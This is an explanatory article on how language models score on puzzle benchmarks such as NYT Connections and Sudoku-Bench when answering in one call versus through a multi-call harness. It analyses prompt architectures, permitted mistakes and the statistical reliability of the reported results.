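# Single-call and multi-call scores of language models on puzzle benchmarks

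## Puzzles, model calls and prompt architectures

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Researchers often test these models on puzzles, and they can set up the test in two ways. In a single-call test, the model has to return the whole answer in one response. In a multi-call test, another program sends the model many requests, perhaps one for each step or guess, and builds the answer from the responses.

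The same model can get very different scores on the same puzzles depending on whether it answers in one call or several. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 84 pencil puzzles, a family that includes sudoku. At its highest reasoning setting, the model solved 20.2% of them when it had to write out every move in one response. It solved 56.0% when it could make some moves, have a program check the board for broken rules, and then continue. Scores are usually higher in the multi-call test, though on some puzzles they are lower.

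### What happens in one model call

A model call is one request to a model and the response it returns. The text in the request is the prompt, which contains the instructions, the puzzle and anything else the sender includes. Software cuts this text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model then generates its response one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

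Chance plays some part in puzzle scores. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical requests may produce different responses even with the randomness setting at zero. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran two current models twice on a little over 200 puzzles, using the same prompts both times. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from solved to unsolved and about as many went the opposite way.

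Each call also has a size limit, the context window, which OpenAI's developer documentation defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and any hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and most of the company's other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones. A sixteen-word puzzle uses almost none of that, but a long series of moves and replies can use a great deal. The longest attempt in Waugh's test ran to 1,221 turns. Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, well before the window is full.

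The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, describes the interface as stateless, so a program has to send the entire conversation history with each new message. That history can include replies that the model never gave. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier text on every call, and OpenAI charges for it each time.

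This gives the programmer a lot of control over what each prompt contains. When a model makes its fifth guess at a puzzle, the prompt may include all four earlier guesses, only the wrong ones, or none.

### Reasoning inside a single call

A reasoning model can work through a puzzle at length within a single call. Developers train these models to write a long chain of intermediate work before the answer, and companies usually hide most or all of it from the user. According to OpenAI's guide to such models, this work can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. At three-quarters of a word per token, 20,000 reasoning tokens come to about 15,000 words, while the visible answer to a word puzzle might be sixteen words long. In the hidden text, a model can propose a solution, find a contradiction, go back and try something else.

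*LLMs as Method Actors* (Doyle, 2024) is a study of how to get better word-puzzle results from language models. Doyle called the single-call test of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, "one-shot", but conceded that the name was "a slight misnomer" because of all the work the model did before responding.

The hidden work within a call can make a large difference. In Waugh's single-call test on 300 puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at the highest setting, using one call per puzzle in both cases. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode in which the system does more model work before it returns a final answer, and this also looks like one call from outside. The number of calls therefore counts exchanges with the model and is a poor measure of the computation inside them. Whether a call is a fair unit of effort is a separate problem.

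### Why researchers use puzzles

Competent people rarely disagree about whether a finished sudoku is correct. Most useful work, such as an essay or a business plan, is hard to grade because they can disagree about how good it is.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose puzzles over the usual mathematics tests because a solver needs only the rules in the prompt, a simulator can check every move, and the answers are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. The experimenter can also adjust the difficulty without changing the rules. Their clearest example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

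Waugh's pencil puzzles have similar advantages. A solver program confirmed that each has exactly one solution, and the checking software can identify which rule a move breaks, such as the rule that shaded cells can't touch. Solutions rarely appear online because the puzzle community considers it rude to post them.

Other puzzles have answers that are harder to score. Sharma and colleagues collected 23,777 riddles, ciphers, logic problems and similar puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set problems for one another and mark the correct answer. Because people phrase answers differently, literal comparison with the reference answer caught only 45–60% of the answers eventually counted as correct, and a second language model had to judge the rest. The collection shows that puzzles still separate current models. GPT-6.1, the best of the nine models tested, solved 74.8%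 of a 255-puzzle sample, and 17 puzzles in the sample went unsolved by any model.

### The rules of Connections

Connections is a daily word game that the *New York Times* launched in June 2023. It has become a common test for language models, partly because answers are easy to grade and partly because the puzzles contain many traps.

The player sees sixteen words and has to sort them into four groups of four, each with a hidden connection. Each puzzle has only one solution. The player submits one group at a time. If the guess is right, the game reveals the connection and removes those four words from the board. The fourth wrong guess ends the game. When three of the four words in a guess belong together, the game displays "One away!" without identifying the odd one out, a hint that *Making New Connections* (Merino, Earle and colleagues, 2024) describes along with the official rules.

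Doyle uses puzzle #430, from August 2024, as an example. Here are its sixteen words in alphabetical order:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | BOO-BOO | BUZZ | DAISY |
| DANCE | FLUB | GAFFE | GOOF |
| JASMINE | LOU | MICKEY | PETUNIA |
| POLLINATE | POPPY | STING | YOGI |

The *Times* colours the groups by difficulty. From easiest to hardest, the solution is:

- **Yellow, blunders:** BOO-BOO, FLUB, GAFFE, GOOF
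- **Green, flowers:** DAISY, JASMINE, PETUNIA, POPPY
- **Blue, things bees do:** BUZZ, DANCE, POLLINATE, STING
- **Purple, first names of Yankees legends:** BABE, LOU, MICKEY, YOGI

Many people will first notice that BOO-BOO, YOGI, MICKEY and DAISY are all cartoon characters, which would fill a group. This is a red herring, a real connection that plays no part in the solution. Doyle also points to MICKEY, DAISY and BUZZ as Disney characters, and JASMINE from *Aladdin* would complete that set.

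In *Missed Connections*, Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024) count 1,820 ways to pick four words out of sixteen, of which four are right, so a random first guess has a 1 in 455 chance of success. There are 2,627,625 ways to divide the whole board into four groups. Once the game has confirmed one group, there are only 5,775 ways to divide the other twelve words, and after a second group only 35. Getting an easy group confirmed first therefore makes the hard groups much easier to find.

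### One prompt, or a loop

When a model attempts puzzle #430 in the single-call version, the program sends it one prompt with the rules and the sixteen words and asks for all four groups. The program then compares the model's response with the solution, and the attempt is over.

Doyle's basic multi-call version runs as a loop:

1. The program sends the rules and the remaining words, and asks for only the one group that the model is most confident about.
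2. In a second call, the model picks the four guessed words out of its own response and puts them in a fixed format.
3. The program checks the guess against the solution. It deletes the words of a correct group from the list. It adds an incorrect group to a list of known wrong guesses and counts a mistake.
4. The program returns to step 1 with the updated lists, and stops at four correct groups or four mistakes.

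Suppose the model wrongly groups the cartoon characters together. In the single-call version, at most one of the four groups in its response can then be right, because the false group takes words from the blunders, the flowers and the Yankees. A reasoning model might still catch the error before it answers, since moving BOO-BOO to the cartoons leaves GAFFE, FLUB and GOOF without a fourth word, but it has to do so without feedback. In the loop, the same error uses up one of the three mistakes that the rules allow. The next prompt lists the cartoon group as wrong, and if the model then finds the flowers, DAISY disappears from the board, which largely removes the trap.

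Doyle distinguishes prompt engineering, the wording of an individual prompt, from prompt architecture, the way a system arranges several prompts and responses. The architecture of a multi-call system specifies which prompts the program sends, in what order, and what passes between them. For example, adding a warning about red herrings changes a prompt. The architecture changes if the model has to collect five candidate groups and review them in a further call before the program submits any.

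The harness is broader still, covering all the software around the model in a test, including the prompts, memory, tools, checks, retries and stopping rule. In Doyle's loop, the harness does two things that the wording of the prompts doesn't show. It rejects invalid guesses, such as a group containing a word that is no longer on the board, and lets the model try again without penalty. It also submits the last four words automatically once the model has found three groups, whether or not the model has identified what connects them.

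Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and data, uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape the model's behaviour, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. It also acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness that lets a model act from the one that runs and grades the test. For puzzle scores, it is safest to use "harness" for everything except the model, because changing any of these parts can change the result.

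Small choices in the game loop and prompt can have a large effect on scores. Todd and colleagues' earlier Connections loop allowed up to five incorrect guesses, whereas the newspaper ends the game at the fourth, and it told the model when a guess was a near miss. Doyle's loop told the model only whether earlier guesses were right or wrong. Todd and colleagues also investigated an earlier report of a 65% success rate on the first 60 puzzles, which was far above their own results. The report's prompts had listed the sixteen words in solution order, one group after another. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 65% of the puzzles with the words in that order and 3.33% with them shuffled.

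That case had a single cause, and the researchers could test it by changing one thing. Moving from one prompt to a loop is harder to interpret because it changes many things at once. In Doyle's test, o1-preview solved 79% of 100 Connections puzzles in one response and all of them through the loop, with no change to the model. A loop's higher score could come from the feedback on each guess, the mistakes that the scoring rule permits, smaller steps, more samples from the model, the earlier work that the program sends back to the model, or the hints about the puzzle that people wrote into the harness.

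## The Connections experiments

Doyle tested eight set-ups, using two models, on the same 100 Connections puzzles, which makes the study a good place to start separating these causes. The puzzles were #331 to #430, which the *Times* published between May and August 2024. Each set-up, or arm, attempted every puzzle once. Five arms used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, which has no hidden reasoning stage. Three used o1-preview, which OpenAI released after the first five arms had finished. The results date from November 2024 and both models have since been superseded, so the scores are useful here for comparing arms, not for judging what models can do today.

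### The five GPT-4o arms

All five GPT-4o arms use the loop described above. The first three differ only in the wording of the prompt.

The Vanilla prompt adapts the newspaper's instructions and gives two example groups. The model may decline to guess, and the harness then prompts it again. The CoT (chain of thought) prompt adds that the model is a professional puzzle solver and ends with an instruction to think step by step, an old technique for getting a model without hidden reasoning to write out its working before it answers. CoT-Scripted raises the number of examples from two to 23 and adds a procedure in which the model finds two words with a connection, looks for others that share it, and starts over if the group doesn't reach four.

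The Actor arm changes the prompt architecture as well. Doyle compares a language model to an actor because it produces a convincing performance of thinking. On this view, a designer should write scenes for the model and break a task down until a good imitation of each step is as useful as the real thing. Doyle thinks brainstorming meets that standard, since an imitation of a list of ideas is still a list of ideas, but that judging which idea is right does not.

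The scene in this case is a national emergency in which terrorists have planted a bomb in a children's hospital, the FBI has flown in a word-puzzle expert, and only the solution to the puzzle will defuse the bomb. Doyle informally compared responses with and without this story and found that, with it, GPT-4o used more of its output to work through possibilities and gave up less often.

Actor then reaches a guess in five stages:

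1. Brainstorm: the harness sends five separate prompts. Each contains one of 24 templates describing a pattern from past puzzles, such as words that can all come before the same word, and the model looks for four words on the board that fit.
2. Extract: a further call copies the possible groups, with the reasons for them, out of the brainstorming notes.
3. Discern: the model compares these groups and picks the strongest.
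4. Decide: another call judges whether that pick is good enough to submit. If it is, the harness stores it. If not, the process goes back to brainstorming.
5. Evaluate: once the harness has stored five candidates, or three after two groups have been solved, the model chooses one of them and the harness submits it.

One pass through the first four stages takes eight calls and yields at most one candidate. By that count, Actor makes at least 41 calls before its first guess, compared with two for Vanilla. The templates also contain much human knowledge about how the puzzles work, which could be a separate cause of any improvement.

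Doyle read through Actor's responses and found that GPT-4o was good at producing candidates but bad at telling which were right. Actor-2 therefore leaves part of the choice to ordinary code. The winner of the evaluation stage goes onto a waiting list, and when two guesses on the list share no words, the harness submits both. It also submits any guess that has reached the list three times. To stop the model from repeating the same group, the harness sometimes hides words that the waiting guesses use.

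Puzzle #430 shows why the overlap rule helps. The false cartoon group overlaps with every true group except the bees, so only the bees could pair with it. The true groups never overlap, so any two of them can pair.

Actor-2's other addition is the "mole" word. After two wrong guesses, the harness takes words from groups that the system has already solved and mixes them back into the list. A guess that contains a mole can't be right, so the harness discards it without using up a mistake. Doyle works out the benefit for a board with eight words left and two moles added. If a bad guess amounts to four words drawn at random from those ten, the chance that it avoids both moles is

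8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3

and the moles would catch the other two-thirds.

Wrong guesses in Connections are often not random, though, because red herrings prompt them. Suppose the system has solved the flowers in puzzle #430 and DAISY comes back as a mole. A cartoon guess now carries no penalty, but DAISY also completes the cartoon group. Doyle acknowledges that extra words may provoke extra bad guesses, and none of the eight arms tests the moles on their own.

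### The three o1-preview arms

Oneshot-o1 is the single-call arm, and Vanilla-o1 is the Vanilla loop with o1-preview in place of GPT-4o.

Actor-o1 keeps the bomb story, the answer patterns and the moles, but merges the first four stages into one call because o1-preview already reasons at length before it answers. Its waiting list is stricter. At first the harness submits guesses only once it has four that share no words, which make a complete solution. After thirteen guesses it needs only three that share no words, and after more than fifteen, only two. It still submits a guess on its own if that guess turns up three times.

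| Arm | Model | Solved | Solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | GPT-4o | 27% | 12% |
| CoT | GPT-4o | 41% | 20% |
| CoT-Scripted | GPT-4o | 56% | 24% |
| Actor | GPT-4o | 78% | 41% |
| Actor-2 | GPT-4o | 86% | 50% |
| Oneshot-o1 (single-call) | o1-preview | 79% | 72% |
| Vanilla-o1 | o1-preview | 100% | 76% |
| Actor-o1 | o1-preview | 99% | 87% |

"Solved" means that the system finished before its fourth wrong guess, and "solved perfectly" means that it made no wrong guess at all.

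### What changed GPT-4o's score

The rise from 27% to 86% is the most striking result for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether several calls beat one. All five GPT-4o scores come from systems that call the model in a loop, and Doyle never asked GPT-4o for all four groups in a single response.

Another experiment partly fills the gap. In *NYT-Connections*, Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami (2024) gave six models one attempt at each of 100 puzzles of medium difficulty, and GPT-4o solved 8%. The puzzles and prompts differ from Doyle's, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, 8% is close to the 12% that Vanilla solved perfectly and far from the 27% that it solved with mistakes allowed.

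Loredo Lopez and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with retries and reported 45%, compared with 8% for a single attempt. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the version with retries gave credit for each correct group, while the single attempt earned credit only if every group was correct.

Among Doyle's GPT-4o arms, the clearest gain was between CoT-Scripted and Actor, where the share of puzzles solved perfectly rose from 24% to 41%. Actor-2 scored higher than Actor by 8 points on one measure and 9 on the other, but differences of that size can easily arise by chance with 100 puzzles. The waiting list and the moles may have helped, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

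Replacing the model made a bigger difference than any of these designs. With the loop unchanged, moving from GPT-4o to o1-preview raised the share of puzzles solved perfectly from 12% to 76%. There were some connections that GPT-4o didn't find in any arm. For example, it never worked out that MED, MUSIC, SANDWICH and SODA can all follow CLUB, while o1-preview did in all three of its arms. GPT-4o also struggled in every arm with AARDVARK, EERIE, LLAMA and OOZE, which begin with double letters.

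### A gain of 21 points or of 4

Oneshot-o1 and Vanilla-o1 are the only single-call and multi-call arms that use the same model and nearly the same plain prompt. Out of 100 puzzles, Vanilla-o1's loop solved 21 more than Oneshot-o1's single call, but only 4 more perfectly.

Most of the difference comes from mistakes that the model could recover from in the loop but not in a single response. Vanilla-o1 made 35 wrong guesses across 24 puzzles and still solved all 24. Any one of those guesses would have made a single-call answer wrong.

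The single-call figures also need care, because Doyle credited Oneshot-o1 with solving seven puzzles in which it got three groups right and one wrong. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of error and explains that models sometimes repeat a word or leave one out; otherwise, the four remaining words would form the correct last group. Doyle counted the seven as solved because the loop arms receive the fourth group automatically once they have found three, but did not count them as solved perfectly.

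That treatment slightly disadvantages the single-call arm. In the loop, a system that finds three groups without an error gets a perfect game, because the last four words must form the fourth group. Some of the seven responses would therefore have been perfect games under the loop's rules. How many depends on the order of the guesses. A faulty group submitted first could count as a mistake, but the harness would reject the same group without penalty once the words it wrongly reused had left the board. On equal terms, Oneshot-o1's perfect score is between 72% and 79%, a range that includes Vanilla-o1's 76%.

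Even taken at face value, a 4-point difference is too small to establish with 100 puzzles. A score of 72% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is roughly how much the score would typically change on a new set of similar puzzles. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to +16 points for the difference between 72% and 76%.

Because the two arms played the same puzzles, a sharper test is possible, one that counts only the puzzles that one arm solved perfectly and the other didn't. In the most favourable case for the loop, there were just four of these and the loop solved them all. Four tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight. Any other arrangement of the results would be even weaker evidence.

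The 21-point gain easily passes the same test. Vanilla-o1 solved all 100 puzzles, so the two arms must have disagreed on exactly 21, all in the loop's favour. That would happen by chance about once in a million tries. The loop clearly helps o1-preview finish puzzles under the newspaper's rules, but these two arms provide no good evidence that it helps the model avoid mistakes.

The evidence that Actor-o1 did this is stronger. It made 19 wrong guesses, against Vanilla-o1's 35, and solved 87% of the puzzles perfectly. Its lead over Vanilla-o1 is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is about the smallest difference the sample can detect. Its lead over the single-call arm is 15 points, or as little as 8 if all seven disputed puzzles count as perfect. Actor-o1 also used many more calls and included much more advice about the puzzle, so the improvement has several possible explanations.

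### Puzzle #410

Actor-o1 failed one of the 100 puzzles, #410, which every other arm solved. The *Times* rated the puzzle's difficulty 2.6 out of 5. Actor-o1 found one group and then made four wrong guesses. Doyle ran every arm on the puzzle three more times to see whether this was bad luck. The totals below include the original attempt.

| Arm | Solved | Wrong guesses in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
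| Vanilla | 1 of 4 | 15 |
| CoT | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| CoT-Scripted | 3 of 4 | 8 |
| Actor | 4 of 4 | 8 |
| Actor-2 | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| Oneshot-o1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Vanilla-o1 | 4 of 4 | 9 |
| Actor-o1 | 2 of 4 | 13 |

(Doyle's text describes Actor-o1 as the only arm to fail the puzzle in the main run. Vanilla and CoT-Scripted failed only in the repeats.)

The single-call arm solved the puzzle four times without a wrong guess. Doyle attributes this to the unusually many red herrings in #410, which he says the set-ups handle differently. A single response has to place all sixteen words in four groups, and a false group tends to leave words that fit nowhere else, which helps the model detect the mistake. Vanilla-o1 can submit one plausible group without checking whether the other twelve words can form three groups.

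Actor-o1 is meant to prevent this by waiting for four guesses that don't overlap. But the requirement loosens over time, and the rule about repeated guesses bypasses it, so the harness submits a red herring if the model proposes it three times.

Actor-o1's two failures should be treated with some caution, since Doyle picked this puzzle because of the first one. Actor-o1 solved the puzzle in two of the three new attempts, but made nine wrong guesses across all three. Vanilla-o1's results are better evidence for the explanation. It had solved #410 in the main run, so the puzzle wasn't picked because Vanilla-o1 had failed it, but it averaged more than two wrong guesses per attempt, compared with about one every three puzzles over the full set. Answering one group at a time made the same model less accurate on this puzzle, though one puzzle can't establish how often this happens.

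Doyle suggests two fixes. The harness could wait to submit anything until it has four compatible groups, which would take more calls. Alternatively, the model could be required to produce a credible full solution containing each guess before submitting it. Doyle notes that the second fix is weak because a model told to find connections tends to find them whether or not they are any good.

### Other rules, other scores

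Earlier experiments used different rules, so their scores are easy to misread when compared with Doyle's. Todd and colleagues ran 250 puzzles three times each with GPT-4-Turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o. In a loop that gave near-miss hints and had a limit of five wrong guesses, the model solved 29.2% of the puzzles, or 38.93% with chain-of-thought prompting.

In a harder version, the model had to submit all four groups together and learned only whether the entire answer was correct. It could still try again after a wrong answer, up to the same limit of five, so this was not a single-call test. GPT-4-Turbo solved 25.56% this way, too close to the 29.2% for one group at a time to rule out chance. With chain of thought, it solved 23.46%, far below the 38.93% for one group at a time. Both versions allowed repeated attempts, so permitted mistakes alone can't explain the gap with chain of thought.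 Working group by group, with more informative feedback, helped when the model wrote out its reasoning.

Doyle cites the 23.46% as the share of puzzles solved perfectly and compares it with the CoT arm's 20%. The two figures measure different things because one allows several wrong answers and the other allows none.

Todd and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the first guess. With chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo went on to solve 58% of puzzles when its first guess was right, 23% when it was one word off and 14% when it was further away. After a near miss, the model often spent its remaining guesses on variations of the same group. Some of this pattern must reflect differences in puzzle difficulty, since an easy puzzle makes both a good first guess and a full solution more likely.

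Samadarshi and colleagues allowed one attempt and gave no feedback. Their prompt included three solved puzzles, some playing tips and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models from 2024, solved 18% of 438 puzzles. The researchers then gave people the same task, requiring them to submit all four groups at once. Twelve novices averaged 1.37 correct groups per puzzle over 100 puzzles, slightly fewer than Claude's 1.52 on the same puzzles. Five regular players averaged 3.06 correct groups over 50 puzzles and completely solved more than 60% of them, while Claude solved 20% of the same 50.

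Doyle concludes from these human results that every o1-preview arm surpassed expert players. Only Oneshot-o1 was tested under the same conditions as the experts, who weren't told whether their early groups were correct. It scored 72% to their 60%, but the experts were five acquaintances of the researchers playing 50 puzzles between them, and the margin of error on that 12-point lead is about 16 points. Human scores also vary a lot between samples. The three people Loredo Lopez and colleagues tested solved 39% of their puzzles in one try.

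*Snap Out of It* (Pandian, Lojo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a workshop on language-model agents, used the most generous rules, allowing up to 20 wrong guesses per puzzle. On 100 puzzles, GPT-4o solved 58% with a basic prompt and 72% with chain of thought. These rates are roughly double and nearly double, respectively, those from Doyle's simplest setups with the same model.

Much of the difference seems to have come from the higher limit on failed guesses. With chain of thought, the average was 8.0 failed guesses per puzzle. Even if every unsolved puzzle ran to the limit of 20, the solved ones took an average of 3.3 each. The newspaper permits only three, so a fair number of those solutions would have been losses in the ordinary game.

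The paper's best system, Snap-Think, solved 98% of puzzles with an average of 1.38 failed guesses, so the high limit on failed guesses probably did little to raise its score. It starts with a careful cycle in which one call proposes a group and another criticises it. When that cycle stalls, because the critic keeps rejecting proposals or several guesses fail in a row, a smaller model makes quick guesses until one succeeds. The paper also tested a more cautious design called TVC. One call proposes four words and names their category, a second call tries to recover the four words from the category name alone, and the system submits the group only if the two match. TVC made only 1.45 failed guesses per puzzle. It solved 56%, fewer than chain of thought, partly because it could stop early when its confidence was low.

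| Experiment | Model and prompt | Form of the answer | Wrong guesses allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loredo Lopez and colleagues | GPT-4o, plain | All groups, one attempt | 0 | 8% |
| Samadarshi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | All groups, one attempt | 0 | 18% |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, chain of thought | All groups, repeated attempts | 5 | 23% |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, chain of thought | One group at a time | 5 | 39% |
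| Doyle | GPT-4o, chain of thought | One group at a time | 3 | 41% |
| Pandian and colleagues | GPT-4o, chain of thought | One group at a time | 20 | 72% |

The models, puzzles and prompts differ between rows, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one rule. It does show why "GPT-4o's score on Connections" is meaningless without the rules.

### Connections scores in 2026

Once o1-preview could solve all 100 of Doyle's Connections puzzles, ordinary puzzles left little room to measure further improvement. Lech Mazur, who maintains a public Connections leaderboard, responded with an extended version that adds decoy words to the board, so a model also has to work out which words belong to no group.

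The extended version still distinguished between good models in early 2026. A February post, *GLM-5 Becomes Top Open-Weights Model on Extended NYT Connections Benchmark*, gives GLM-5 a score of 81.8 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking 78.3. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

By June, scores had less room to rise. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had taken the lead on a Connections list for older models with 92.7, ahead of Sherlock Think Alpha at 92.5. The *Times* had published only about 1,100 puzzles by then. Even if a test used all of them, a score near 93% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, four times the gap between those two models. Connections scores can still distinguish a strong model from a middling one, but the ranking at the top of such a list is now mostly noise.

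## Feedback and permitted mistakes

Doyle's loop changed three things at once for o1-preview. It gave feedback on each guess, permitted three mistakes and shrank the board after each correct group.

Players learn much more from being told that a guess is right than from being told that it is wrong. A correct first guess rules out 99.8% of the possible ways to divide a Connections board, and a wrong one rules out 0.2%. A player who guesses at random has a 1 in 455 chance of finding a true group on the full board, 1 in 165 with twelve words left, and 1 in 35 with eight.

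Models don't guess at random, so being told that a guess is wrong can help them more than this arithmetic suggests. For example, it can rule out a red herring, such as the cartoon characters in puzzle #430. But the model only benefits if the rules let it guess again.

### Feedback when no mistakes are allowed

If the game ended at the first wrong guess, the only feedback a player could act on would be that the previous guess was right. An ideal solver doesn't need this feedback. In a single call, it can choose its first group, assume that the group is correct, choose a second from the other twelve words, and so on, making the same guesses as it would over several calls. Its chance of a perfect game is therefore the same either way.

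Real models fall short of this ideal. Removing four words from the prompt adds no information about the solution, but the model no longer has to keep track of those words and can't mistakenly use one twice. This fits Doyle's results, in which the loop clearly raised o1-preview's share of puzzles solved but not its share of perfect games.

### How much three mistakes are worth

A simple model shows how much of that rise the permitted mistakes could produce on their own. Let q be the chance that a guess is right, and assume that q is the same for every guess and that the guesses are independent. The player needs three right guesses, because the fourth group follows automatically. The chance of a perfect game is then

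P(perfect) = q³

A game with exactly one mistake has three right guesses and one wrong one. The wrong guess can come first, second or third, but not last, because the third right guess finishes the puzzle. That gives 3q³(1 − q). Two mistakes can fall in 6 different orders and three mistakes in 10, so

P(solved) = q³[1 + 3(1 − q) + 6(1 − q)² + 10(1 − q)³]

Vanilla-o1, the plain loop with o1-preview, solved 76% of its puzzles perfectly, so q is about 0.913. The expression in square brackets is then about 1.315, and the predicted share of puzzles solved is 99.9%, compared with the 100% Doyle observed.

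So the permitted mistakes are enough to explain the perfect record. A player who is right nine times out of ten will hardly ever make four mistakes before three correct guesses, even without learning from the mistakes. This calculation holds only if the harness confirms correct groups and stops the model from submitting the same wrong group again, as Doyle's harness does.

The same formula does badly for GPT-4o:

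| Arm | Solved perfectly | Implied q | Predicted solved | Observed solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 12% | 0.49 | 64% | 27% |
| CoT | 20% | 0.58 | 80% | 41% |
| CoT-Scripted | 24% | 0.62 | 85% | 56% |
| Actor | 41% | 0.74 | 96% | 78% |
| Actor-2 | 50% | 0.79 | 98% | 86% |
| Vanilla-o1 | 76% | 0.91 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Actor-o1 | 87% | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The formula spreads a model's errors evenly over all the puzzles, whereas GPT-4o's errors cluster on the hard ones. If Vanilla has a 75% chance of success on each guess in 28% of the puzzles and no chance in the other 72%, the formula gives 12% solved perfectly and 27% solved, which match the observed figures. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results, so this doesn't prove that the puzzles divide so neatly. But it shows that permitted mistakes can let a model solve nearly every puzzle within its reach and still leave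 its score at 27%.

Doyle's breakdown of the failures supports this. The Actor arm partly solved 21 puzzles before it used up its permitted mistakes. In those puzzles it found 16 of the yellow groups, which are the easiest, and 15 of the green, but only 3 of the blue and none of the purple. Finishing a puzzle requires finding three groups, so at least one must be blue or purple. GPT-4o was failing on particular connections, and more guesses don't help much when the model can't identify the connection.

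This is clearer when the rules allow more mistakes. Pandian and colleagues allowed 20 wrong guesses. With that limit and Vanilla's q of 0.49, the formula predicts that GPT-4o would solve more than 99.9% of puzzles, but the model solved 58% with a basic prompt.

Even Vanilla-o1's errors cluster somewhat. It made 35 wrong guesses over the 100 puzzles, while the formula predicts about 28. Eleven of the 35 came after an earlier mistake on the same puzzle, compared with a predicted five or so. Errors were still too rare for any puzzle to have four.

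### Sudoku-Bench

A useful comparison would keep the loop but allow no mistakes. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It tested language models on 100 sudokus, of which 15 have a 4×4 grid, 15 a 6×6 grid and 70 the usual 9×9. Twenty are difficult ordinary sudokus from the Japanese publisher Nikoli. Most of the others are variants with extra rules, for example that the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base.

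In the multi-call mode, the model has to place at least one digit per response, and the program replies with the updated board. The model can't take a digit back, and the attempt ends at the first digit that differs from the solution. In the single-call mode, the model has to give the whole grid at once. These are the results for the eight models that solved at least one puzzle and have complete scores in both modes:

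| Model | Single-call | Multi-call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6% | 9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 6% | 8% |
| QwQ 32B | 6% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 2% |

The average is 6.5% for a single call and 5.6% for the loop. Each model attempted each puzzle once per mode, so gaps of two or three puzzles could easily be chance, and only the drop for Qwen 3 30B looks large enough to be real. These results are roughly consistent with the argument about perfect games. The model gets confirmation whenever the game continues, and the board fills up, but it can never recover from an error.

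Seely and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that the loop slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles. On the 4×4 grids, where nearly all the successes were, four models did better in the loop, five did worse and one did the same. On the 6×6 grids, no model solved a puzzle in the loop, but with a single call per puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two and o3-mini solved one.

They say the difference is small because the models' main problem is finding the break-in, the insight that makes the first digits possible, and not the steps that follow. One puzzle, *Ascension*, starts with an empty grid. An expert took about four and a half minutes to work out that one particular cell had to be a six, and about 35 minutes to solve the whole puzzle. None of the models made any progress on it.

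The number of correct digits supports this explanation for the large grids. On the 9×9 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before its first error, and no other model with a complete score did better. A model that fails on the second or third digit doesn't get far enough to benefit from the board getting easier as it fills up. Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company that released the benchmark, reported that some models in an earlier round of tests did reasonably well when they started from partly completed grids. But a model in this loop never has the chance to act on feedback that a digit is wrong, so the small difference between the modes isn't good evidence that feedback is useless in sudoku.

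Scores have risen since. The newest figure seems to come from a late 2025 newsletter, Projects of AI's *GPT-5 becomes first AI to solve full 9x9 puzzles*, which reports a solve rate of 33% for GPT-5, nearly double the previous record. It doesn't specify the mode. Its headline is incorrect, because o3-mini had already solved 2.9% of the 9×9 puzzles (two of the 70) in the original results. Several generations of models have come out since GPT-5, so the best models could probably score well above 33% now.

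### Answer keys and rule checks

Answer-key feedback is information from the known solution about whether a guess is right. Connections has to rely on it because no program can work out from the rules alone that BUZZ, DANCE, POLLINATE and STING belong together. The harness therefore looks the group up in the solution.

Other puzzles allow checks that don't use the solution. A second 5 in a sudoku row visibly breaks a rule, but a 5 in a cell where the solution has a 7 may cause no visible conflict until twenty moves later. A rule checker would accept that 5, but Sudoku-Bench's multi-call mode ends the attempt. Sakana AI describes a typical failure in which every step looks consistent with its neighbours and the contradiction appears near the end.

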